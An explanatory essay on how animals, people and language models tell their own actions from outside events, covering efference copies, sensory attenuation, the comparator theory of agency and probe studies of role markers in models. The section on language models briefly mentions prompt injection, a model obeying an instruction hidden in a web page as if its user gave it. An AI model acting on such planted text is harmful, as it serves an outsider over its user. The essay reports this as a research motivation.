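# Whether learned systems can tell their own actions from external events

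## The problem of telling one's own actions from outside events

When an eye turns ten degrees to the left, the image of a still room slides across its retina. The image would slide the same way if the eye stayed still and the room swung ten degrees to the right. The retinal image alone cannot distinguish the two cases, according to *Visual Stability and the Motion Aftereffect*, a study of human vision. Yet people make rapid eye movements about three times a second and do not see the room jump.

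Anything that acts faces some version of this problem, because its actions change what it senses next. Nervous systems solve it at least in part. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) write that an animal that discounts the effects of its own movements is left with the input most likely to reflect outside events. They add that the same mechanisms may contribute to the human sense of agency, a person's experience of controlling their actions and, through them, outside events. Robots and software agents also act on their surroundings and register the results, and language models read back the text they produce. Researchers now examine both the internals and the behavior of these learned systems to test whether any of them can tell its own contributions from everything else.

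### Reafference and exafference

*A History of Corollary Discharge* recounts that the German researchers Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt named two kinds of sensory input in a 1950 paper. Reafference is input caused by a system's own actions, and exafference is input caused by something outside the system.

The same sense organ can deliver both reafference and exafference. Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, give the example of gravity sensing. A jellyfish has small gravity sensors around the rim of its bell that respond when the animal tilts. Their response is reafference if the jellyfish tilted itself by swimming and exafference if a wave tipped it over. The balance organs of the human inner ear also deliver both. Most of the stimulation they receive in daily life comes from people's own movements,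 but experiments on them have often used a device to move the person's head or body. *From Reflexes to Prediction* discusses this contrast at length. A few sensors deliver only exafference. For example, an animal that never moves may have a light sensor that sets its daily rhythm, and nothing the animal does changes the light.

A line of arithmetic shows what is missing in the other cases. Suppose the scene turns by w degrees and the eye turns by e degrees, both measured in the same direction. The image then shifts relative to the eye by

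r = w − e.

A retinal shift of r = −10 could mean that the eye turned by 10 while the scene stayed still, that the scene turned by −10 while the eye stayed still, or that both moved. The shift alone therefore cannot determine both the eye's movement, e, and the scene's movement, w. If e is known, w can be calculated as r + e. Without e, a brain could guess that the scene is still, since whole scenes rarely move on their own, but the guess would be wrong whenever the scene did move. Separating the two reliably requires information from outside the retina, which could come from an efference copy (a copy of the outgoing command, sent to the parts of the brain that process input) or from sensors in the eye muscles.

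Miura and Scanziani (2022), in *Distinguishing externally from saccade-induced motion in visual cortex*, found that mice use such information. They recorded from the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, while mice made saccades (rapid eye movements) in front of a striped pattern. They also shifted the stripes by amounts that matched the animals' own saccades ("pseudo-saccades"). The image moved across the retina in much the same way in both conditions, but the neurons responded differently. A classifier trained to read the direction of pseudo-saccades from the neurons' activity did poorly on real saccades.

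The difference came from a nonvisual signal. When the researchers blocked all activity in the retina with a drug, 97 of 225 neurons still responded to saccades, and their activity began to change before the eye moved. The signal reached the visual cortex from the pulvinar, a region deep in the brain. When the researchers silenced the pulvinar but left the eyes working, real saccades produced activity much like that of pseudo-saccades, and the classifier performed better on them. The mouse's visual cortex therefore needs this signal to tell the two kinds of motion apart. Miura and Scanziani think the signal may be an efference copy, though they cannot rule out that its later part comes from the eye muscles.

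### The same problem in a language model

A language model receives its own output as input. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software outside the network then draws one token from this distribution and adds it to the sequence, which becomes the input for the next step. Researchers call this sequence the context. In a chat or agent application, the context also contains the user's questions, the developer's instructions, documents and tool results, all in the same kind of token as the model's output.

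This problem does not arise in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a fixed collection. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, point out that during pretraining the model's predictions never affect what it reads next. The model therefore has no reason to learn what its own output looks like as input. Once the model writes answers, its earlier words become part of its input, and mistaking the source of text can cause harm. For example, the model may follow an instruction hidden in a web page as if its user had given it.

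The most obvious clue to the source of a text in a language model's context is its role label. The program that runs the model uses a chat template to tag each message as belonging to the user, the assistant, a tool or the system (the developer's standing instructions). But a developer can insert text that the model didn't write into the assistant's turn, which is called a prefill, and a user can paste a model's earlier answer into a new question. So "who wrote this?" can mean either which role the text is labelled with or whether it is on-policy, which means that the model itself generated it. A careful experiment varies one of these and holds the other fixed.

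What the model has to work with, beyond the tokens, is a set of internal states. For every token and every layer of the network there is a long list of numbers, the activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the main stream of activations as a running sum:

h(layer) = h(previous layer) + attention + MLP.

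Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, while the MLP, a small network inside each layer, transforms the information at a single position. Attention computes three further lists for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, turns the matches into weights, and adds up the earlier tokens' values according to those weights. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the software caches them instead of recomputing them. Later steps have access to earlier ones through this cache. It holds more than the words, because each layer computes its keys and values from activations that already reflect a good deal of processing. A later step may therefore be able to use some of what an earlier step computed in preparation for upcoming text.

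The cache doesn't record how a token got there, though. In the equations that Barez and colleagues set out, the activations depend only on the sequence of tokens and the network's fixed parameters. If a model generates a sentence and someone later types the same sentence into the same place, with the same labels, the activations will be identical apart from rounding errors. A standard language model receives no second signal with the token like the one the mouse's visual cortex receives with the image. If it can recognise its own text, it must do so from the label, the wording, and whatever it computed before the token arrived, including how likely it had found that token.

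### Probes, causal edits and reports

A source marker is an internal state that differs depending on whether a system treats content as its own or as coming from outside. Researchers usually look for one in a neural network with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the network's activations. A typical probe multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds a constant and converts the result into a prediction such as "own" or "other". If it predicts correctly on new texts, the activations contain information about that property.

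Even if a probe can separate the assistant's messages from the user's, the model may not use that distinction. As Barez and colleagues explain, the information may be left over from earlier processing, with no later step that reads it. The probe may also be detecting something else, such as politeness, if the assistant's messages in the training examples are politer than the user's. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes in its taxonomy of such claims that many probes can reach the same accuracy while relying on different directions in the activations, so accuracy alone cannot identify the direction the model uses, if it uses any.

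A causal edit tests for use. The researcher changes the activations and watches the output. If w is the direction along which a probe reads the property, then

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

removes that direction from the activations h and leaves the rest alone. Alternatively, the researcher copies part of the activations from one run into another, a method known as activation patching. A change in the output of the predicted kind is evidence that the model used the information. A failure to change the output is weaker evidence of the opposite, because the network may hold the same information in a second place. Successful edits need checking too, since a large enough disturbance of any kind will alter what a network does.

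The two methods can disagree, and a probe alone can mislead researchers about where a network uses information. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a small image network to count black shapes on a grid. In the final layers, a probe could read the total from the activations for a part of the image that contained a shape, with over 90% accuracy. But replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different total didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did badly, but copying the activations for a single shape from an image with two shapes into an image with one changed the answer from one to two.

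Neither method yields a source report, which is an explicit answer about whether the system or something else produced a given piece of content. A report is behaviour, and it can be correct even if the system cannot tell the sources apart. A model that claimed to have written every message would be right about all of its own, so its claims are evidence of this ability only if it claims messages from elsewhere less often. A report can also be wrong or missing even when the system's internal states distinguish the sources, if nothing connects those states to the answer.

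### Three questions

For any system that acts, then, there are three things to find out:

- Does it process its own outputs differently from other input?
- Does it hold a source marker that it uses?
- Can it report the source?

For the mouse, the answer to the first question is yes, at least in the visual cortex. The signal from the pulvinar serves as a marker there, and silencing it is a causal intervention. Miura and Scanziani measured neural activity but did not test what the animal does with the difference. The third question does not apply directly to a mouse.

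Language models can respond differently to the same claim depending on whether it is labelled as their own reasoning, but the mechanism behind this is unresolved. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then presented an exact copy of the claim under another label. On 30 arithmetic problems, Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so in 87% of cases when the copy appeared in a block marked as memory. The difference is large, but the researchers had picked problems on which the model had already failed to correct itself, so its size is a poor guide to ordinary use. A probe on the final layer could not predict which errors the model would correct, and the researchers did not identify the internal mechanism.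 They had also written the claim themselves, so the experiment tests the effect of the label, not whether the model can recognize its own writing.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the best example of all three answers differing. The researchers placed each of 150 short, neutral texts in a conversation as an assistant message, a user message or a system message, changing only the role. In 13 of 25 models, the activations for the assistant version differed more from those for the other two versions than those two differed from each other. The researchers then asked each model who had written the message. Seven models attributed the assistant version to themselves clearly more often than the other versions. Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for the assistant version and at most 0.07 for the others. All seven were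 among the 13 models with distinct activations for the assistant version, and the other six could not report the source.

The six models that cannot report whose message it is certainly carry a marker, but the evidence that they use it is thinner. Li and colleagues made causal edits in six other models, all among the seven that could already report the source. In each, replacing a few directions per layer with those from the user version removed the claim of authorship. For the models with a marker and no report, the evidence of use is that their next-token predictions shift with the role. The assistant label typically shifted these predictions about 1.3 times as much as a change from user to system did, compared with about five times in the models that could report. So the models that cannot report the source probably still process the assistant's messages a little differently.

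Telling one's own actions from outside events is a narrower ability than having a self-model, which often means a representation that a system has of its own body, behaviour or causal influence. In that broad sense, a language model has a self-model if it can state facts about itself. It could have learned some of these facts, such as its developer's name, from its training text, as it learned the names of capital cities. G. and Lindsey mention research on whether models know that they are being tested or are in real use, and research in which models described habits that they had picked up in training without being told about them. A model could do well on such tests and still be unable to tell which of two paragraphs in its context it had written. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 16 models had published scores on a graduate-level science test, and those scores had almost no relation to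 whether a model carried the marker or could report the source.

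## How nervous systems predict and cancel the effects of their own movements

The nonvisual signal that reaches the mouse's visual cortex during an eye movement fits a nineteenth-century idea from the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz. He proposed that the visual world looks stable because the brain subtracts an internal reference signal from the motion on the retina (*Visual Stability and the Motion Aftereffect*). The idea had other early advocates, but *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* credits the breakthrough to experiments published in 1950 by von Holst and Mittelstaedt in Germany and Roger Sperry in the United States.

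Von Holst and Mittelstaedt studied a reflex in flies. When a fly's surroundings move to the right, the fly turns right to follow them. A voluntary turn to the left also sweeps the scene rightward across its eyes, yet the fly doesn't turn back. To test whether the fly switches the reflex off while it moves, they rotated a blowfly's head by 180 degrees about the body's long axis and held it there with wax, so that a left turn swept the scene leftward. If the reflex were off, this should have made no difference, but the fly circled continuously in whichever direction it had started. In darkness it moved more or less normally.

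Subtracting expected image motion from actual image motion explains the circling. If a left turn normally produces 10 units of rightward motion and the nervous system subtracts the 10 it expects, nothing remains to trigger the reflex. With the head upside down, the same turn produces 10 units of leftward motion, or −10, and subtracting the expected 10 gives −20. The reflex responds to this large leftward motion by turning the fly further left, which produces more leftward motion, so the fly keeps turning.

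Sperry rotated one eye of a pufferfish and covered the other with foil, and the fish swam in circles. He then removed parts of the nervous system to see which ones the circling depended on. Removing the balance organs, the forebrain or the cerebellum had no effect, but the circling stopped when he removed the part of the optic tectum (a visual area in the midbrain) that received input from the rotated eye. Sperry concluded that signals about movement and signals from the eye come together there. Removing that part doesn't prove this on its own, because it would also have cost the fish much of its vision through the rotated eye.

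Von Holst and Mittelstaedt called the internal signal an efference copy, and Sperry called it a corollary discharge. Many researchers now use the terms interchangeably, but *A History of Corollary Discharge* reserves "efference copy" for a signal that cancels expected input and uses "corollary discharge" for any motor signal that changes sensory processing.

### From command to subtraction

In the modern version of the theory, the motor system sends a command to the muscles and an efference copy of it to a forward model, a model that predicts the input that will follow from a given action. When the input arrives, the nervous system subtracts the prediction and passes on the remainder. If x is the observed input, a the effect of the animal's own action and u the external input, then

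x = a + u.

The animal has only x and a prediction â of its own effect, so its estimate of the external input is

û = x − â = u + (a − â).

The estimate of external input equals the true external input plus the forward model's error. Suppose a sensor registers 12 units and the forward model had predicted 10. The remaining 2 units may come from an outside event, or the movement may have produced all 12 because the muscles were fresh or the water was colder than usual. Errors can also hide events. If the movement produced 10 units and an outside event added 2, a forward model that predicted 12 would give an estimate of zero.

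A single remainder is not enough to distinguish an error in the forward model from an outside event, but repetition helps. An error in the forward model tends to recur whenever the animal repeats the movement, while most outside events do not. A nervous system can therefore improve its predictions by adjusting them whenever the same remainder keeps following the same command. However, it will also learn to cancel an outside event that happens to coincide consistently with its commands.

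### The singing cricket

Proving that an animal uses an efference copy requires care, because movement also stimulates sensors in the muscles and skin. Certain crayfish neurons stop responding to moving objects while the animal moves its eyes, but they also stop when an experimenter moves the eyes and there is no command to copy. Researchers usually block the movement while the nervous system keeps issuing commands.

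A male field cricket sings by rubbing its forewings together, which exposes the ears on its front legs to about 100 decibels. Poulet and Hedwig (2003), in *Corollary Discharge Inhibition of Ascending Auditory Neurons in the Stridulating Cricket*, used a drug to start crickets singing and recorded from AN1, a neuron that carries information about song to the brain. Some crickets sang normally. Others had only one wing, so they made the singing movements silently. In a third group, the researchers isolated the central nervous system from the body, so that it produced the motor pattern of song without any movement. In four of five recordings from that group, AN1 still received inhibition in time with this pattern. Because there was no sound or movement, the inhibition had to come from the motor circuit.

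Researchers also played artificial song to crickets that were singing silently. Between chirps, the auditory neuron AN1 responded to each pulse of sound with about five spikes (electrical impulses) at a rate of 337 per second. During chirps, it produced only one or two, at 97 per second. After loud song-like pulses, AN1 fired 21% fewer spikes per burst in response to quieter sounds. A weaker response to the cricket's own song therefore keeps its hearing more sensitive during the pauses between chirps.

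In *The cellular basis of a corollary discharge* (2006), Poulet and Hedwig traced the inhibition to a single neuron. Activating it reduced the auditory neurons' responses, and inactivating it in a singing cricket removed the inhibition. The neuron plays no part in producing the song. Crickets also inhibit their responses to the air that their wings stir up. In *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons* (2014), Schöneich and Hedwig found inhibition in time with the song in two neurons of the pathway that triggers escape from predators.

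All of this is gating, which is cruder than the subtraction in the formula. The signal carries the timing of the song, and it also weakened AN1's response to the experimenters' sounds, which the cricket hadn't made. In the earlier example, 10 of the 12 units came from the animal and 2 from outside. A gate that lets through a tenth of the input passes on 1.2 units, of which only 0.2 come from the outside event, while an accurate subtraction leaves all 2. Gating suits the cricket because its chirps are short and it can listen between them.

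### How the electric fish learns its prediction

Mormyrids, a family of African fish, emit brief electric pulses from an organ near the tail. The efference copy of the pulse command has a different effect on each of their three electric receptor pathways. In one, which detects other fish's pulses, it blocks the response for a few thousandths of a second, much as in the cricket. In another, which senses nearby objects by how they distort the fish's own pulse, it strengthens the response because that pulse is the useful signal. So an animal may need to identify its own input to use it as well as to cancel it.

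The remaining pathway detects the faint electric fields of prey. Each pulse the fish emits disturbs its receptors for 100 to 200 milliseconds, and a hunting fish may emit up to 60 pulses a second. At that rate, the next pulse comes before the disturbance ends, so a gate that blocked the whole disturbance would stay closed.

The neuroscientist Curtis Bell found that this pathway subtracts instead. He paralysed fish with a drug that silenced the electric organ while the brain continued to issue pulse commands, and he delivered an artificial pulse after each command. Neurons in the electrosensory lobe, the first brain region to process these signals, responded strongly at first, but within minutes the response had almost gone. When Bell stopped the artificial pulses, the command alone, which previously had no effect on these neurons, changed their firing in a way that looked like the original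 response turned upside down. Researchers call this a negative image. It faded over the following minutes as the commands continued without pulses.

The raw material for the negative image comes from granule cells, small neurons that pass on the efference copy at a range of delays. If gᵢ(t) is the activity of granule cell i at time t after the command, and wᵢ is the strength of its connection to a neuron in the lobe, the cells together contribute

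n(t) = w₁g₁(t) + w₂g₂(t) + …

Learning brings n(t) close to −a(t), the inverse of the pulse's own effect, through a local rule. The connection from a granule cell to the receiving neuron weakens when the cell's signal arrives just before the neuron fires a particular type of spike, and strengthens when the signal arrives after the spike. If the fish's pulse always makes the neuron fire too much 30 milliseconds after the command, the connections from granule cells active just before that moment weaken until the excess is gone. Where the pulse makes the neuron pause, the connections strengthen instead. The neuron's leftover activity serves as the error signal, so the circuit needs no outside teaching signal.

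Cancellation is only partial, but it carries over to new conditions. Dempsey, Abbott and Sawtell (2019), in *Generalization of learned responses in the mormyrid electrosensory lobe*, paired commands with artificial pulses at 10 per second for 10 to 20 minutes. Afterwards, 34% of the response's power remained at that rate. At 40 and 60 pulses per second, which the fish had not experienced in training, 48% and 63% remained, almost the same as in fish trained at all three rates. The neurons responded as strongly as before to pulses that arrived without a command, so fatigue does not explain the reduction. A simulation of the circuit at first did worse than the fish, because it learned the slow rate too exactly and cancelled far too much at the fast one. Letting the connection strengths decay towards a baseline, a standard way to reduce overfitting in machine learning, improved the simulation,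 but it still fell short of the real neurons until the researchers re-examined how granule cells behave at high rates.

Enikolopov, Abbott and Sawtell (2018), in *Internally Generated Predictions Enhance Neural and Behavioral Detection of Sensory Stimuli*, found that negative images help both the neurons and the fish itself detect prey-like signals, and that disrupting the learning makes both worse at it. Prediction is harder for a freely swimming fish than in Bell's experiment, because the electrical effects of a tail movement change when the fish is beside a rock. Later recordings from freely swimming fish, described by Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute, indicate that the same brain region combines motor signals from the tail with several kinds of sensory signal to filter out the fish's own contribution to what it senses. This kind of forward model uses information about the animal's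 situation as well as its motor command.

The gate in the communication pathway must also stay accurate, but it can adjust without learning from experience. Jarzyna and Carlson (2026), in *Shared Neural Substrates Support Seasonal, Developmental, and Evolutionary Shifts in Sensorimotor Integration*, gave four fish a form of testosterone, which made their pulses more than twice as long as those of four untreated fish. A longer pulse excites the fish's own receptors later, so the gate has to close later. In the treated fish, the efference copy kept its usual timing at the first relay stations but ran about 0.4 milliseconds late from one station onwards. Earlier work had shown that the hormone shifts the gate by acting directly on the brain, without sensory feedback.

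### Self-tickling and force matching

When people speak, their brains seem to predict the specific sound of their own voice. The auditory cortex responds less to a person's voice while they talk than when they listen to a recording of it. *A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) reports that this reduction disappears if an experimenter distorts the voice as the person speaks. A gate that simply dampened all sound during speech would have reduced the response to the distorted voice too.

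A familiar human example is that most people cannot tickle themselves. *Tickle me, I think I might be dreaming!* describes an apparatus that Weiskrantz and colleagues built in 1971 to find out why. People felt the least tickle when they moved the device themselves and the most when someone else moved it. The tickle fell in between when the device moved the person's hand along with it, so that the arm supplied feedback but the brain issued no command. Both the command and the feedback therefore seemed to reduce the tickle.

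In *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli* (Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert, 1999), participants moved one robot with their left hand, which made a second robot stroke their right palm. They consistently rated this touch as less tickly, intense and pleasant than the same touch from a robot acting alone. The researchers could also add a delay between the movement and the touch. *Why can't you tickle yourself?* (2000), a review of such experiments, reports that the reduction in sensation shrank as the mismatch between predicted and actual touch grew.

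Expectations can influence ratings of ticklishness, since people know whether they are moving. Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003), in *Two Eyes for an Eye*, measured force instead. Six pairs of people took turns pressing on each other's left index finger through a small motor-driven lever, each trying to return the force they had just felt, and the forces escalated. The researchers proposed that people feel their own push as weaker than an equal push from someone else, so both players press too hard and both honestly report that the other pressed harder.

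The brain may predict a self-made touch and weaken the sensation in advance, or it may register the touch in full and weaken it only after judging, from everything that happened around that moment, that the touch was self-made. *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive* (Bays, Flanagan and Wolpert, 2006) reports a way to distinguish these explanations. Ten participants tapped with the right index finger on a sensor above the left one, and a motor immediately tapped the left finger with a force of 2.7 newtons. The participants then compared this tap with a second one of varying strength. The first tap felt 0.71 times as strong as it was, compared with 0.95 times when it was delayed by half a second. At a ratio of 0.71, a player in Shergill and colleagues' game who wanted to return a force of 1 newton would have to press with about 1.4 newtons.

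On one trial in six, the researchers secretly moved the sensor away, so the right finger met nothing but the left finger still received its tap at the usual moment. If the brain judged after the event whether the tap was self-produced, the missing contact should have revealed that it was not. The tap still felt only 0.73 times as strong. In a second group of ten people, the right finger never touched anything, although its movement reliably set off the tap on the left. This group felt no clear reduction.

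This differs from the fish, whose circuit learns to cancel almost anything that reliably follows a command. The second group had about 250 trials in which the movement predicted the tap, but that didn't make the tap feel weaker. People apparently have to expect one part of the body to touch another. Cemeljic, Job and Kilteni (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Predictions of bimanual self-touch determine the temporal tuning of somatosensory perception* by testing the left finger at different points while the right hand reached towards it. Forces felt progressively weaker as the hand approached, weakest at the moment of touch, and normal again afterwards. The effect disappeared when people made similar reaches but had no reason to expect contact.

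People's predictions of their own touch can adapt to a delay. Participants in *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch* compared an immediate self-made touch with one that came 150 milliseconds late. After repeated exposure to the delay, they picked the late touch as more ticklish less often than before. Kilteni and Ehrsson (2024) likewise found in *Dynamic changes in somatosensory and cerebellar activity mediate temporal recalibration of self-touch* that repeated delays weakened the usual dampening of self-touch.

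### Action, expectation or attention?

Researchers disagree about whether these effects come from the efference copy. A person who presses a key to make a tone also knows that the tone is coming and when, and may be paying attention to their finger. Any of these could make the tone seem quieter. If the efference copy is responsible, a tone that people merely expect should not seem quieter. The rival view, predictive processing, holds that the brain responds less to everything it expects, and that people's own actions are just an especially good basis for expectations.

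*Sensory Attenuation in the Auditory Modality as a Window Into Predictive Processing* (Kiepe, Kraus and Hesselmann, 2021) reviews the experiments on sound, which have conflicting results. Many of them measure the N1, a deflection in the brain's electrical activity about a tenth of a second after a sound. Kaiser and Schütz-Bosbach found a smaller N1 for highly predictable tones that people only listened to. When people pressed a button in response to the same cue, the N1 was larger, the opposite of what the efference-copy account implies. But Klaffehn and colleagues made the timing of a tone predictable with a progress bar and saw no effect on the N1. Harrison and colleagues separated predictable timing from control over the timing, and found that each contributed to the reduction but the two together didn't account for all of it.

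In experiments by Fritz and colleagues with a virtual button, people heard their own sounds as quieter only when they were attending to something else, such as touch. Reznik and colleagues found that loud self-made tones seemed quieter than they were, while very faint ones seemed louder, an increase that simple subtraction cannot explain.

Han, Jack and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory attenuation in the absence of movement*, tried to give people control over a tone without movement. The tone played unless the participant pressed a key by a certain moment, so they could cause it by doing nothing. The N1 response to these tones didn't differ from the response to tones that participants merely knew were coming, but a slightly later response (the Tb) was smaller and a still later one (the P2) was larger. The N1 also didn't change in a second experiment, where a key press caused the tone, so these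 results don't show that the N1 reduction depends on movement. In both experiments the tone came at least a second after the decision, which may be too long for a motor prediction to last.

The evidence on touch also conflicts. *The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression* reports that people who touch themselves while someone else tickles them feel the other person's tickling less. An exact prediction of one's own touch should not weaken the feeling of another person's, so the researchers infer a more general kind of inhibition. By contrast, *Temporal adaptation of sensory attenuation for self-touch* cites an experiment in which self-touch felt weaker only when people moved their own hand, not when something else moved it.

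The case for an action-based prediction is strongest for touch between a person's own hands. In Bays and colleagues' experiment, the second group could predict the tap from their movement and had to divide their attention just as the first group did, but the tap felt no weaker to them. The link between a key and a tone is as arbitrary as the link between that group's movement and the tap, which may be why the studies of sound are so inconsistent. Speech differs because people have practised it since infancy. Still, the result with distorted voices doesn't settle whether the prediction comes from the action, since a distorted voice is also unexpected. Whitford and Ford point to newer evidence from inner speech, which produces no sound for the brain to expect. Inner speech also reduces activity in the auditory cortex, and it follows a signal from the motor cortex like the one before speech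 aloud.

Whichever account is right, the weakness of a sensation is poor evidence of what caused it. Kiepe and colleagues note that a self-made sound that the brain has weakened is hard to tell from a softer sound made by somebody else. To tell them apart, the brain must keep some other trace, such as the prediction itself or the fact that it matched. The comparator theory of agency addresses whether such a match also produces the experience of having acted.

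### What the mechanism requires

The part of the nervous system that processes sensory input must receive the motor command, or a signal derived from it. When an experimenter moves a crayfish's eyes, there is no motor command, so the nervous system can rely only on feedback from the movement itself.

A nervous system has to map a copy of a command to the command's expected effects before it can subtract them. For example, it has to convert "turn left", an instruction to muscles, into an expected pattern of motion on the retina. The original theory left the origin of this mapping mostly unexplained. *Rediscovering Richard Held* describes how the psychologist Richard Held later added a store of past commands, each paired with the input that had followed it. A new command would retrieve its expected result from this store. Held wanted to explain how people adapt when an experimenter changes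 the relation between their movements and what they see. The mormyrid's granule cells do a similar job, but the connection strengths summarise past episodes instead of storing each one. For a plain gate, the mapping can be as simple as a delay, which hormones or evolution can set.

The prediction and the input also have to reach the same place, in a compatible form and at the right time. Researchers know which neurons receive both in the electric fish, and which connections link one identified cell to the auditory pathway in the cricket. The location is much less certain for human speech. Whitford and Ford link the comparison of prediction and input to the cerebellum and to an area near the auditory cortex, but describe both links as speculative.

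## How people come to feel that they caused something

Someone who presses a doorbell and hears it ring normally feels that they rang it. The psychologist Chris Frith proposed that this feeling, called a sense of agency, depends on a comparator, a process that compares the predicted effect of an action with the input that arrives. In his account, people feel a sense of agency when the two match closely, but the event seems to have some other cause when they differ greatly.

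The comparison is part of a theory of how the brain controls movement. When a person reaches for a cup, the brain can compare the forward model's prediction with the goal straight away and correct the command before the hand goes off course. It can compare the prediction with feedback only after the hand has moved. Recent versions of the theory link the sense of agency to this later comparison.

### Delusions of control and inserted thoughts

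The theory grew out of attempts to explain schizophrenia, as Christensen and Grünbaum (2018) recount in *Sense of agency for movements*. Some patients believe that an outside force moves their body. Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, quote one who said, "My fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them." *Agency and Anxiety* describes another, who believed that a computer in his brain was steering him left and right. He had no doubt that the moving body was his own. In most such cases, the movement also matches what the patient intended.

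Blakemore and colleagues suggest that these patients are not aware of the forward model's prediction. People normally report that a movement began about 80 milliseconds before it did. That is too early for feedback from the movement, so the experience of starting it probably comes from the prediction. A patient who was unaware of the prediction would know what they wanted to do and notice that their hand had done it, but would not feel that they had started the movement. The motor system might still use accurate predictions outside awareness, which would explain why these patients have no obvious trouble controlling their movements.

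*The case for the comparator model* (Carruthers, 2010) reviews experiments that support this account. Frith and Done had participants fire a virtual gun with a joystick, and sometimes hid the bullet for the first two seconds of its flight. Patients with delusions of control made no more mistakes than other patients or healthy people, but they corrected fewer of them while the bullet was hidden. They seemed not to know which way they had moved until they saw the result. Poor access to feedback from the hand could cause the same difficulty, but Carruthers thinks a faulty prediction is more likely, partly because experiments have found that some people with schizophrenia can tickle themselves.

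Stirling and colleagues gave patients related tests, such as making a drawing without seeing it and then picking out its original orientation. After the researchers adjusted for IQ, people with schizophrenia as a group did no worse than healthy people, but those with delusions of control still did worse. The difficulty therefore seems to be linked to particular symptoms rather than to the illness as a whole. *Exploring psychotic symptoms* reports unusually high activity in the left parietal cortex when people with acute psychosis made their own movements, as expected if their brains were not dampening the feedback from those movements.

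Frith used the same mechanism to explain thought insertion, the belief that someone else is putting thoughts into one's mind. The main difficulty, according to *The comparator account on thought insertion, alien voices and inner speech*, is to say what the brain would be comparing. Lifting an arm involves a motor command to copy and sensations to predict, but concluding that it will rain seems to involve neither. The intention to have the thought cannot take the place of the command, because an intention is itself a thought and would need an earlier intention. Predicting the thought is just as puzzling, since predicting that one will think "it will rain" arguably already involves thinking it.

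The philosopher Shaun Gallagher has also questioned what such a comparator would be for. Another person can push someone's arm, so the brain needs to tell pushes from movements it started, but nobody can push a thought as directly. Stephens and Graham add that everyone has thoughts that come to mind unbidden. The theory doesn't explain why people accept these unbidden thoughts as their own while patients disown the inserted ones. By 2012, Frith himself had concluded that his theory could not account for thought insertion.

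The prediction account better explains inner speech, which follows a signal from the motor cortex. If the brain failed to predict a patient's inner speech, the speech might seem as vivid as a real voice. That could explain hallucinated voices, but it would explain inserted thoughts only if patients experienced those as voices too.

### Movements and outside events

A person who presses a doorbell may feel that they moved their finger and also that they rang the bell. Christensen and Grünbaum argue that researchers have used the comparator to explain both feelings without noticing the difference. A forward model that works from motor commands could plausibly predict where the finger will go. The sound is harder to predict, because the same press might ring a bell or switch on a light, depending on the button. Turning a car key starts the engine after a delay, which a person can predict only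 with some experience of cars.

Christensen and Grünbaum doubt that the brain needs a comparator even to produce the feeling of having made a movement. They propose that a person feels that they moved a finger because their brain issued the signal to move it. In their account, a mismatch between predicted and actual feedback might weaken that feeling, but a match adds nothing to it. Like the comparator account, theirs requires the motor signal, but it doesn't require the prediction or the comparison.

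Some evidence from brain surgery fits this view. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, describe how Desmurget and colleagues electrically stimulated the brains of seven patients. Strongly stimulating the parietal cortex made patients report movements they had not made. A match between predicted and actual feedback cannot explain those reports, because there was no movement to produce the feedback. Stimulating the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, made patients move without noticing. A signal that moves the muscles is therefore not enough for a sense of agency. Christensen and Grünbaum think the relevant signal arises before the final command to the muscles. But they cite evidence that it comes from the premotor cortex, which is hard to reconcile with the unnoticed movements.

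Researchers also tried to create a false sense of having moved. Nine people each rested a hand in a device that could lift their index finger. A green light meant that they should lift the finger themselves, and a yellow light, on about a fifth of the trials, meant that they should keep it still. On half of the trials, the device lifted the finger at about the moment when the person would have lifted it. If a match between the movement people had prepared and the one that occurred were enough to make them feel that they had moved, they should sometimes have mistaken the device's movement for their own. In 3,600 trials, participants wrongly claimed to have moved after a yellow light only 11 times, and some of these mistakes came when the device had not lifted the finger. A second experiment, in which people sometimes had to switch fingers at the last moment, produced no illusion either.

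These results challenge the comparator theory less than they seem to. The theory requires a prediction made from an efference copy, and a person who successfully keeps still may never produce that copy. In that case, both accounts imply that the person should feel no agency.

The case of I.W., a man who lost his sense of touch and of limb position after an infection, is a problem for the motor-signal account. While telling a story with his hands hidden behind a screen, he made 14 gestures in 20 seconds and then announced that he was starting to use his hands. His brain had been issuing commands, but he apparently had no sense of making the gestures. Carruthers takes this to suggest that the sense of agency requires feedback. The case is not conclusive, because people may have little sense of agency over the gestures they make while talking, and Carruthers notes that nobody has systematically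 compared I.W. with healthy speakers.

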